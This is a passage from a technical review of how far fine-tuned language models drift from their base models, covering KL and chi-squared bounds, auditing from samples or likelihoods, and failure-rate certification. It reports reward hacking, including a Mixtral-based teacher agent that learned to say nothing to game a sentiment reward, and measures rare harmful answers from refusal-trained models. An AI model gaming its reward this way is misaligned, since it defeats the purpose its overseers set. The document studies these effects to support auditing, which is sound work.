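K depends on how simply the reward, the event and the target reward level can be described, and on a constant for the planning code. It does not depend directly on the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations leave fewer simple events unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

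The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. No real base model performs Solomonoff induction. The policy is also dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of other work. The theorem still identifies a general weakness of imitation. A careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour in a new situation, and reward training can exploit that uncertainty.

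To look for this effect in practice, they fine-tuned an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student, and another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded. The design of the agent's network enforced a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent spent most of its budget on switching to this pattern, and continuing it used little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful at producing empty replies. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent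 at 20. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

If a model within 10 nats of the base model always fell silent, the base model would have to fall silent in at least one conversation in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. They infer that the agent was further from the process that produced the training text than from the base model, but they could not measure its distance from that process.

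The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned enough. They acknowledge that it did not test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, because silence was simple for other reasons.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the model uses 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help.

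If the set contains the true description of the demonstrators, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would, so N is 1 in the terms used above. In particular, it gives probability zero to any action the demonstrators would never take. Lowering the probabilities in the denominator can only increase a KL divergence, so a model within 1 nat of this imitator is also within 1 nat of the demonstrators.

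A parameter alpha controls how readily the imitator drops hypotheses about the demonstrator. The true description of the demonstrator stays in the set of hypotheses with probability at least 1 - delta if alpha is less than delta times that description's initial weight. Nobody knows this weight for real demonstrators, and the exact method cannot be computed. Several trained models could replace the set of hypotheses, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

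### A bound on true value from chi-squared divergence

KL doesn't limit the rise in the average reward error when the error has heavy tails, because KL depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example with 0.22 nats, outputs with huge errors became ten billion times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 23. The chi-squared divergence in that example is 100 million. If the error's tail is t^-3, the error has variance 0.75, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for event rates limits the rise in the average error to sqrt(0.75 × chi-squared), while KL still gives no limit. If the tail is t^-2, the variance is infinite, so chi-squared divergence gives no limit either.

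Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to turn a rise in the reward into a guarantee about true value. Let r' and v' be the reward and the true value in standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model, and let rho > 0 be their correlation there. The difference d = r' - rho v' then has mean 0 and variance

1 + rho² - 2 rho² = 1 - rho².

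With w again for the likelihood ratio, the fine-tuned model's average of d is E_base[(w - 1)d]. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most sqrt((1 - rho²) × chi-squared). Rearranging gives

E_p[v'] ≥ (E_p[r'] - sqrt((1 - rho²) × chi-squared)) / rho.

If the right-hand side is positive, the model has improved in true value. This holds only if the base model can also produce every output the fine-tuned model produces, because the correlation contains no information about other outputs.

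Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true values with the assumed correlation. Writing g for E_p[r'], the rise in the reward in standard units, they obtain

E_p[v'] ≥ rho g - sqrt((1 - rho²)(chi-squared - g²)).

The bound is tighter because v' - rho r' is uncorrelated with r'. We can therefore subtract g r' from w - 1 before applying Cauchy–Schwarz, which reduces the average square from chi-squared to chi-squared - g². Both bounds are positive under the same condition, g² > (1 - rho²) × chi-squared.

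In the three-output example, suppose outputs A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and -2, while their rewards remain 0, 1 and 2. The reward overrates C badly, but C is rare under the base model, so the correlation is still 0.35. The last three rows of the table convert the results back to the original units of true value.

| | Tilted, beta = 1 | Tilted, beta = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in reward, standard units | 0.62 | 4.96 |
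| Chi-squared divergence | 0.42 | 69.2 |
| Correlation needed to guarantee a gain | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Lowest change in true value, Laidlaw and colleagues | +0.0090 | -2.89 |
| Lowest change in true value, Liu and colleagues | +0.0095 | -1.61 |
| Actual change in true value | +0.0095 | -1.61 |

The same reward produces a small real gain at beta = 1 and a large loss at beta = 0.25. With only three outputs, the tighter bound is exact. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are cases in which no model has a bound above zero even though a better model exists.

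Rho is the quantity nobody can certify, because measuring it requires the true values of a representative sample of outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reward's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is at most a fraction epsilon of the variance of the true value, then rho is at least 1 - epsilon. But measuring that error also requires true values. Human ratings can substitute for them, but the guarantee then covers only the ratings.

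For heavily trained models, the bound is positive only if the correlation rho is almost perfect. Song and colleagues trained a summarisation model to a KL divergence of 27.1 nats. Chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL) - 1, so for this model it was at least 590 billion. Even if the model's reward had risen by ten standard deviations, the bound would be positive only if rho were within about one ten-billionth of 1. The theorem is therefore useful only for models that stay much closer to the base model.

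### Chi-squared penalties in training

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested chi-squared divergence as a training penalty. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on a reward from a 70-million-parameter model, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true value. The base model scored 16.37 on this stand-in. Training without a penalty reduced the median score to 9.16, while the median was 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty. They tried nine strengths of each penalty, and five improved on the base model with chi-squared, compared with two with KL.

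The comparison is flawed because its KL penalty used the K3 estimate in the loss, which gives the wrong gradient. The experiment is therefore evidence that the chi-squared penalty works better than a common implementation of KL, but not that it works better than a correct one.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing the distributions of responses is enough. An agent that acts over many steps also influences which situations it encounters, so the bound requires the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over situations and actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model could choose doses similar to the reference model's at each step and still produce very different glucose levels. They trained a second network to estimate the likelihood ratios, clipped its contribution to the reward, and dropped the top and bottom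 1% of values when averaging. Clipping and dropping values stabilise training, but a certificate cannot leave out the most extreme ratios.

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimisation. Their method maximises the average reward minus beta times the sum of KL and half the chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) equal to the same constant for every output gives

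r(y) = beta (w(y) + log w(y)) + constant.

The constant cancels when we compare two responses, as Z does in DPO, so the new loss replaces log w with w + log w. It also clips the resulting difference in rewards. The KL term remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to zero, and the formula does not hold there.

Adding the chi-squared term limits the likelihood ratio much more tightly than the KL penalty alone. In the three-output example at beta = 0.25, the optimum gives C a probability of 6.5%, compared with 84% under the KL penalty alone. With the true values from the table above, the average true value rises from 0.070 to 0.159. A stronger KL penalty doesn't give the same benefit. At beta = 0.80, it reaches the same average reward, 0.42, but produces C 9.2% of the time and lowers the average true value to 0.052.

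Huang and colleagues prove that with n preference pairs, their method's average true reward falls short of any chosen comparison model's by at most an amount proportional to sqrt(C/n), for a suitable beta. C is 1 plus the comparison model's chi-squared divergence from the base model. DPO's guarantee depends instead on every model that training could reach.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and a known R, and that the network can represent the optimum exactly. The bound includes a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5. The error falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting that factor would take about 485 million times as many.

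Nobody can certify that a real network contains the required optimum. The best beta is also unknown, because it depends on the true reward and on the divergence of the comparison model. Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data. A developer can use a default beta that works for every comparison model, but the shortfall then grows with C instead of the square root of C. For a comparison model with C = 100, the guarantee is ten times weaker.

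## Measuring distance from the base and from the target after training

The chi-squared bounds on true value, like most of the earlier guarantees, take a distance as given. Someone has to measure that distance on the finished model, and their access limits what they can measure. A customer of a hosted model can only collect outputs. A developer, or an auditor who has the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models, can also compute the probability each model assigns to any text.

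### With samples only

Suppose an auditor knows the base model completely but can only draw outputs from the fine-tuned model. Deciding whether the two are identical or at least a distance eps apart is called identity testing. With N possible outputs, this takes on the order of sqrt(N)/eps² samples in the worst case, according to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021).

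The square root arises because the auditor has to rely on repeated outputs to distinguish the models. Suppose the base model is uniform over N outputs and the fine-tuned model is uniform over half of them, so the total variation distance between them is 0.5, and the auditor doesn't know which half. A sample of n outputs contains about n²/2 pairs, and a pair matches with probability 1/N under the base model and 2/N under the fine-tuned one. Until n approaches sqrt(N), a sample from either model is unlikely to contain repeats, and the auditor can't tell which model produced a list of distinct outputs.

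With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about N = 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. At eps = 0.1, identity testing then takes around 10^237 samples. If the auditor also has only samples from the base model, not its probabilities, testing takes about 10^315.

Identity testing is also the wrong test here, because fine-tuning always changes something. A useful test has to accept models within a small distance of the base and reject those beyond a larger one. If the two distances differ by a constant factor, such as 0.05 and 0.1, the test needs on the order of N/(eps² log N) samples, or about 10^469. Canonne and colleagues worked out how many samples are needed for tolerances between zero and this level. With the sample size for identity testing, a test can tolerate differences up to about 1/sqrt(N), which here is 10^-235.

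These bounds rule out a general-purpose test that certifies closeness from samples for every pair of models. A particular model may be easier to test, because the worst case is a nearly uniform distribution and language models are far from uniform. *On Certifying Source Sampling Hardness in Quantum Generative Modeling* (Liu, Placidi and Rinaldi, 2026) uses a bound that depends on the reference distribution. If the most likely output has probability 2^-h, identity testing takes at least on the order of 2^(h/2)/eps² samples. For a factual question whose most likely answer has probability one half, this bound is trivial. For a 100-token story whose most likely version has probability 2^-100, it is roughly 10^17 samples at eps = 0.1.

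Assumptions about the fine-tuned model can reduce the number of samples needed. If its output were known to consist of independent bits, for example, the auditor would only have to estimate how often each bit is 1. But the evidence for such an assumption must come from outside the samples. Large differences can also be easy to detect. If a model has collapsed onto one answer, a few draws will show it. The number of possible outputs does not affect how well a sample estimates the rate of one specified event.

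Samples provide even less information about KL divergence. Without further assumptions, they cannot give a finite upper bound, because the fine-tuned model might produce an output that the base model never does. Such an output makes the KL infinite, even if it is too rare to appear in the sample.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider an auditor who knows the fine-tuned model's probabilities exactly but has only n samples from the base model. They prove that any method whose lower bound on KL is reliable for all distributions will seldom report more than log n. Suppose we replace the base model with a mixture that draws from the fine-tuned model with probability 1/n and from the base model otherwise. The mixture gives every output at least 1/n of its fine-tuned probability, so the KL from the fine-tuned model to the mixture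 is at most log n. But at least a quarter of the time, n draws from the mixture all come from the base model, so a method that often reported more than log n for the base model would often report a false bound for the mixture.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit for an auditor with n samples from each distribution. A million samples can support a lower bound of at most 13.8 nats. An auditor without likelihoods would need about 590 billion samples to demonstrate the 27.1 nats that Song and colleagues measured for a summarisation model.

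### Fréchet distance and kernel scores

For images, developers usually compare feature statistics, using measures such as the Fréchet distance. This distance depends only on means and covariances, so it can be zero for very different distributions. For example, a feature that is +1 or -1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero even though their total variation distance is 1.

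Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on a chosen measure of similarity between images, and a small value does not limit total variation. Suppose a fine-tuned model only reproduces a million images memorised from the base model. The total variation distance between the two models is practically 1, because almost everything the base model can generate is missing. With similarities scaled between 0 and 1, the MMD is about 0.001. Comparing 10,000 images from each model would miss the change because the sampling noise is about 0.01, although a search for exact duplicates among the fine-tuned model's images would find about fifty.

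A large MMD, however, does prove that total variation is large. With the same scaling, total variation is at least half the MMD, so an MMD of 0.4, after allowing for sampling error, proves a total variation of at least 0.2. A small MMD limits the change in averages of functions that are smooth according to the chosen similarity, which can be worth certifying if those averages are what matters.

### Total variation from likelihoods

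Likelihoods make total variation easy to estimate. The distance is the sum of p(y) - p_base(y) over the outputs that fine-tuning has made more likely. Taking out a factor of p(y) gives

TV = E_p[max(0, 1 - p_base(y)/p(y))].

The auditor draws outputs from the fine-tuned model, computes both likelihoods and averages the quantity in brackets. In the three-output example at beta = 1, this quantity is 0 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.84 for C, and its average is 0.161, as before.

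Because each value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true distance within sqrt(log(2/delta)/(2n)) of the sample average, with probability at least 1 - delta. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.014, regardless of the number of possible outputs. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) proves that order 1/eps² queries are enough with this kind of access and that no method can improve on that order in general. Its method tolerates small relative errors in the likelihoods, but the likelihoods must be those of the deployed distribution, so the auditor has to apply the deployed temperature and any exclusion of unlikely tokens before computing p(y).

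Some hosted models don't provide likelihoods but let a user supply the beginning of a text for the model to continue. An auditor can then estimate the probability of a text piece by piece, by sampling many continuations of each beginning and counting how often the next piece matches. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) shows that for strings of L binary symbols, order L²/eps² samples per string are enough, and that no estimator can do better than this order. About 1/eps² such estimates for each model then give the total variation distance. A 100-token text is about 1,600 binary symbols, so at eps = 0.1 the total is around 26 billion samples per model, ignoring constants. This is slightly idealised, because an ordinary interface does not let a user fix half a token. Taking that many samples would be expensive, but it is far fewer than 10^237.

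A margin of 0.014 is still far too wide for rare events, because total variation adds directly to the bound on an event's probability. Narrowing the margin to one in a million with the same inequality would take about 1.8 trillion samples.

Total variation also approaches 1 for long texts and becomes uninformative. Suppose the base model makes a fair binary choice at every position, and fine-tuning changes the odds to 55:45. The distance is 0.05 for one position, about 0.74 for 500 and 0.975 for 2,000. At 2,000 positions, even an accurate estimate could hardly distinguish this mild change from a complete rewrite. KL keeps growing, from 0.005 nats for one position to 10 nats for 2,000.

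### Why a sample average does not certify KL

The log likelihood ratio that KL averages has no upper limit. Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves exactly like its base except that once in 10,000 draws it produces a particular string of 1,000 random tokens. If the base model gives that string a probability of 10^-4,700, the true KL is

0.0001 × log(10^-4 / 10^-4,700) - 0.0001 = 1.08 nats.

A sample of 10,000 outputs misses the string 37% of the time. When it does, every output in the sample has the same log ratio, -0.0001, so the average is also -0.0001 and the usual standard error is zero. If the deployed base model excludes unlikely tokens, the string may have a base probability of exactly zero, in which case the true KL is infinite.

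A proved likelihood-ratio cap removes this difficulty. With a cap of M = 16, no log ratio exceeds 2.77. The auditor can raise any value below -2.77 to -2.77, which can only increase the average, so the upper bound remains valid. All values then lie in an interval of length 5.55, and with 95% confidence the true KL is at most 0.07 nats above their average over 10,000 samples. Without a cap, the sample average estimates the KL with no guarantee.

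### How KL adds up over tokens

The log likelihood ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. KL therefore adds up as well:

KL(p || p_base) = E_p[KL_1 + KL_2 + ... + KL_T],

where KL_t is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the first t - 1 tokens of a text from the fine-tuned model. The networks give the whole next-token distribution at each step, so the auditor can calculate every KL_t exactly instead of relying on the one token that the model happened to sample.

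Amini, Vieira and Cotterell prove in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) that this per-token calculation is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of the plain average of log ratios. The estimate also can't be negative. They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The table gives the estimated KL in nats and the standard deviation of the estimates.

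| Estimator | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio (K1) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| K3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The per-token calculation needs about half as many samples as K1 for the same precision. K3 varied less than K1 in the three-output example, but it fails badly here because it contains the ratio p_base(y)/p(y). That ratio is enormous for the occasional negative review, which the base model would write often and the fine-tuned model almost never writes. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's low average to numerical errors in computing the ratio. An auditor should not reuse K3 from the training code to measure a model that has moved far from its base.

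The exact calculation does not solve the problem of unseen texts either. In the example with the random string, it captures the chance that the fine-tuned model might start the string at the first token, but it cannot measure the divergence at the other 999 tokens unless the model writes them. If the string is missing from the sample and the base model gives its first token a probability of 1 in 50,000, the calculation gives about 0.0001 of the 1.08 nats.

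The KL in a sample may be concentrated at a few token positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. On competition mathematics, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for a model trained with the more restrictive SimpleRL recipe. On average, the changes were largest near the start of the response.

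The few changed positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the fine-tuned model's choices during generation raised accuracy towards the fine-tuned model's level. Using a similarly small number of base-model tokens in the fine-tuned model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

A low KL per token is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model has stayed close to the base. If a 1,000-token response has 980 unchanged positions and 20 with a divergence of 0.5 nats each, the average is only 0.01 nats per token. But the total is 10 nats, which is enough to make an output that was one in a million under the base model common after fine-tuning. Certificates should state the total KL for a whole response.

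### Distance from the tilted distribution

A developer who wants to know how close training came to p* can divide the identity for J by beta and rearrange it:

KL(p_theta || p*) = log Z - E[r]/beta + KL(p_theta || p_base).

The average reward is easy to estimate, and the last term is the KL just discussed. For a diffusion or flow model with a stochastic sampler, replacing this KL with the path KL gives an upper bound on the left-hand side. The developer still has to estimate Z separately for each prompt.

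If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/beta) lies between 1 and exp(1/beta), and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. The table assumes a million base samples for one prompt. It uses a one-sided bound with 95% confidence because only an underestimate of Z makes the model look closer to its target than it is.

| | beta = 0.2 | beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value of exp(r/beta) | 148 | 485 million |
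| Margin above the estimate of Z | 0.18 | 590,000 |
| Samples needed for a margin of 0.18 | 1 million | about 10^19 |

At beta = 0.2 the result is useful. Since Z is at least 1, a margin of 0.18 adds at most 0.17 nats to log Z. Suppose the estimate of Z is 3.0, and 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned model have an average reward of 0.40 and an average log ratio of 1.0, with a proved cap of 16. The estimated distance from p* is log 3.0 - 2.0 + 1.0 = 0.10 nats. Taking each term at the unfavourable end of its margin gives

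log 3.18 - 0.388/0.2 + 1.07 = 0.29 nats.

Each margin has a 5% chance of failing, so the certificate has at most a 15% chance of being wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance from p* is then at most 0.38.

At beta = 0.05, the same method can lead an auditor to conclude that a model unchanged by training has reached its optimum. Let the reward be 1 for an output that the base model produces once in a million draws and 0 for everything else. Then Z = 1 + 0.000001 × 485 million = 486, and the tilted distribution produces that output 99.8% of the time. If training has changed nothing, the model is log 486 = 6.19 nats from its target. But a million base samples have a 37% chance of not including that output, in which case the estimate of Z is exactly 1 and the computed distance is zero.

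### Bounding log Z from both sides

Better estimates of Z draw from a distribution q that produces high-reward outputs more often and correct for the difference with weights. The weight of an output is

w(y) = p_base(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / q(y) = Z p*(y) / q(y).

Its average over draws from q is Z. Taking logarithms first and then averaging gives a lower bound when the outputs come from q, and an upper bound when they come from p*:

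E_q[log w] = log Z - KL(q || p*) and E_p*[log w] = log Z + KL(p* || q).

If q is the fine-tuned model, the lower bound on log Z is J/beta, which is already available from training. Averaging K weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. The upper bound requires one output from p* and the other K - 1 from q. In the three-output example at beta = 0.25, log Z is 3.57. With the base model as q, the expected lower and upper bounds are 0.44 and 7.25 for one sample, and 3.54 and 3.61 for a thousand.

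A real language model has far too many outputs for this to work with complete texts drawn from the base model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore steer the sampling while the texts are still unfinished. Their method writes K texts in parallel. After each token, a learned "twist" function estimates the average of exp(r/beta) over the ways the base model could finish each text. The method then copies promising texts, drops poor ones and continues. Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twist function is bad, though a bad one leaves the bounds far apart.

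For the upper bound on log Z, one of the K texts is an exact sample from p*, and it is kept through every round of copying and dropping. The expected logarithm of the estimate is then at least log Z.

Both bounds hold on average over runs, but a certificate requires one that holds with a stated probability. Markov's inequality gives such a bound without any limit on the weights. In runs that include an exact sample from p*, the reciprocal of the estimate averages at most 1/Z, so with 95% confidence, log Z is at most log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats above the logarithm of a single estimate. With ten independent runs, each with its own exact sample, the auditor can take the logarithm of the largest estimate and add only 0.3 nats at the same confidence level, because the bound fails only if all ten estimates are too low.

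The difficulty is obtaining an exact sample from p*. When rewards are at most 1, rejection sampling can produce one by drawing outputs from the base model and accepting each with probability exp((r - 1)/beta) until one is accepted. At beta = 0.2 this takes at most 148 draws on average, but at beta = 0.05 the average can reach 485 million. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where the target was rare toxic stories, it could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

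If the target sample is only approximate, the guarantee no longer holds, and close agreement between the upper and lower bounds is not evidence about Z. In the example with the one-in-a-million output, suppose a sampler has never found that output and supplies an ordinary one as its "target" sample. Every weight is then 1, and both bounds give log Z = 0, although the true value is 6.19.

Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to measure how far trained models were from their targets. One target was a 33-million-parameter story model's distribution, reweighted by the probability that a classifier would call the story toxic. A model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended 0.98 nats from this target in KL(p_theta || p*) and 1.32 nats in KL(p* || p_theta). The second divergence is more sensitive to outputs that the trained model has stopped producing. In the three-output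 example at beta = 0.25, the model that never produces C is 1.81 nats from p* in the first direction and infinitely far in the second.

In another task, the models had to write 15 tokens that would lead into a given 10-token ending. Exact target samples are easy to generate because the base model can write 25 tokens, and the first 15 are then an exact sample for the ending formed by the last 10. PPO finished 19.4 nats from the target on average, and 14.1 nats when the divergence is measured in the opposite direction. A method that trains directly on target samples reached 13.3 and 4.9 nats, respectively.

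## Testing failure rates by sampling the fine-tuned model

An auditor can bound how often a model produces one specified kind of bad output by fixing the model, the distribution of prompts and the judge that labels each output, then drawing outputs independently and counting the failures. The resulting certificate holds regardless of how the model was trained. Its main drawback is that certifying a lower failure rate takes proportionally more draws.

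### The exact binomial bound

Let a be the model's true failure rate. The probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n independent draws is

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) a^i (1 - a)^(n - i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. This probability falls as a rises. The exact upper limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of a at which it equals delta, the accepted probability of error. Any higher rate would produce so few failures with probability below delta, so the limit is too low in at most a fraction delta of tests.

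With no failures, the equation is (1 - a)^n = delta, and the limit is just under log(1/delta)/n. For delta = 5% the logarithm is about 3.0, which gives the rule of three: after n draws without a failure, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand such draws give a limit of 3 in 10,000, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

| Failures in 10,000 draws | Upper limit per 10,000, with 95% confidence |
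|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

Hoeffding's inequality worked well for total variation, but after 10,000 samples with no failures it would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. That is forty times higher than necessary, for the same reason that Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events.

A model with an acceptably low failure rate can still fail a strict test. If the true rate is one in two million, 3 million draws will contain no failures only 22% of the time. A developer who wants to certify a rate of one in a million and allow for a single failure should plan for 4.7 million draws. The developer has to set the number of draws and allowed failures in advance, because a tester who discards every failed test and starts again will eventually get one that passes.

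The draws must also be independent, including the prompts. Suppose an auditor samples 100 prompts and draws 100 outputs for each, and the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad prompts, in which case none of the 10,000 outputs fail. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.03% for a model that fails 1% of the time. To certify an average over prompts, the auditor needs a fresh prompt for every output.

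### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training and release the one that tests best. Suppose twenty checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 3.1 in 10,000, and the developer tests each on its own 10,000 draws. Each checkpoint has a 4.5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the twenty shows none is 60%. The developer would release that checkpoint with a certified limit of 3 in 10,000, which is below its true failure rate.

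The simplest correction divides the error probability delta equally among the K candidates. If each limit fails with probability at most delta/K, the chance that any of them fails is at most delta, so the developer may choose any candidate. After n clean draws, the limit becomes log(K/delta)/n. This is 6.0 in 10,000 for twenty checkpoints and 9.9 in 10,000 for a thousand. K must include every candidate whose results could have influenced the choice, including those that differ only in temperature or system prompt.

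Fresh draws are often cheaper. To certify 3 in 10,000 with the correction, each of the twenty checkpoints would need about 20,000 clean draws, or 400,000 in total. A developer can instead choose a checkpoint by any method and then test only that one on 10,000 new draws, with no correction. But if this final test fails and the developer moves on to the next checkpoint, the correction applies again. (Some calibration methods choose the model or its settings as part of the guarantee, and they have their own rules.)

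### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Safety tests often collect only one answer per question, so they reveal little about rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. A fine-tuned judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

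| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors could account for part of the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a model that never misbehaved. But if the judge's false alarm rate was the same for every model, it cannot have been much above 2 in 100,000, or Olmo's share would have been higher. False alarms at that rate would affect only about 18% of requests, far below the shares for the Llama and Qwen models.

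Even when none of 10,000 sampled answers to a request is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is still fairly high. At 95% confidence, it is 3 in 10,000 for one request chosen in advance, and 8.7 in 10,000 if the limits must hold for all 313 requests at once.

A limit for one request also doesn't carry over to paraphrases of it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

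### Importance sampling

Estimating such small probabilities by plain sampling takes many draws, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the same kind of reweighting that improved the estimates of Z. Here q is a second model that fails more often. Each failure y counts with weight p(y)/q(y), where p is the model under test, and each harmless output counts as zero. The average over draws from q is

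sum of q(y) × p(y)/q(y) over bad outputs = sum of p(y) over bad outputs = a.

The estimate is unbiased if q can produce every bad output that p can. Suppose p fails once in a million draws, q fails half the time, and every failure has a weight of 0.000002. Then 100 draws from q estimate p's failure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 100 million draws for the same precision.

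To build q, Angell and colleagues used activation steering. They averaged the model's internal activations separately over harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model generated its answer. Steering too strongly produces failures the original model would hardly ever generate, which makes the importance weights erratic. They therefore mixed the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

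The estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain draws would usually contain no failures. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures in 10,000 draws, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. The plain estimates are also imprecise at low rates. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000.

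### Why an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

Suppose the tested model fails in two ways, one with a probability of 1 in a million and the other with a probability of 9 in a million. The auditor steers q toward the first kind of failure, so q produces it half the time. But q produces the second kind only once in a billion draws, and each such draw has a weight of 9,000. The estimate is still unbiased, because these rare draws add 9 in a million to it on average.

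A sample of 1,000 draws from q has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a failure of the second kind. Without one, the estimate is about 1 in a million with an apparent standard error of 3%, while the true rate is 10 in a million. The actual standard error is about 900 times the true rate, and nearly all of it comes from the rare samples that do contain such a failure.

An unbiased estimate of the failure rate gives a lower bound on the true rate. Because the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds twenty times the true rate at most 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate.

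An upper bound on a requires a limit on the weights of bad outputs. If no bad output has a weight above W, then a is at most W times q's failure rate. With W = 0.01, 30,000 draws from q with no failures would certify that a is at most one in a million, using a hundredth of the draws that plain sampling needs. But this requires a proof that q makes every bad output at least a hundred times as likely as the tested model does, including kinds of bad output that nobody has thought of. Mixing the original model into q does not provide that proof, because even if half of each next-token probability comes from the original, the weight can still double at every token, and after 100 tokens the cap is about 10^30.

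Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the method to events as rare as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion draws to estimate the probability of an event that rare with a relative standard error of 10%. They train q by fine-tuning the model to raise a smooth score related to the event, so they do not need examples of the event to start. A KL penalty keeps q close to the original model, and training strengthens the penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven.

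Most of the tests measured how often a chosen token appears in a short text, because the answer could be checked. At each step of ordinary sampling, the network gives the probability that the next token is the chosen one. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that a text contains it, even if the token never appears in the sample.

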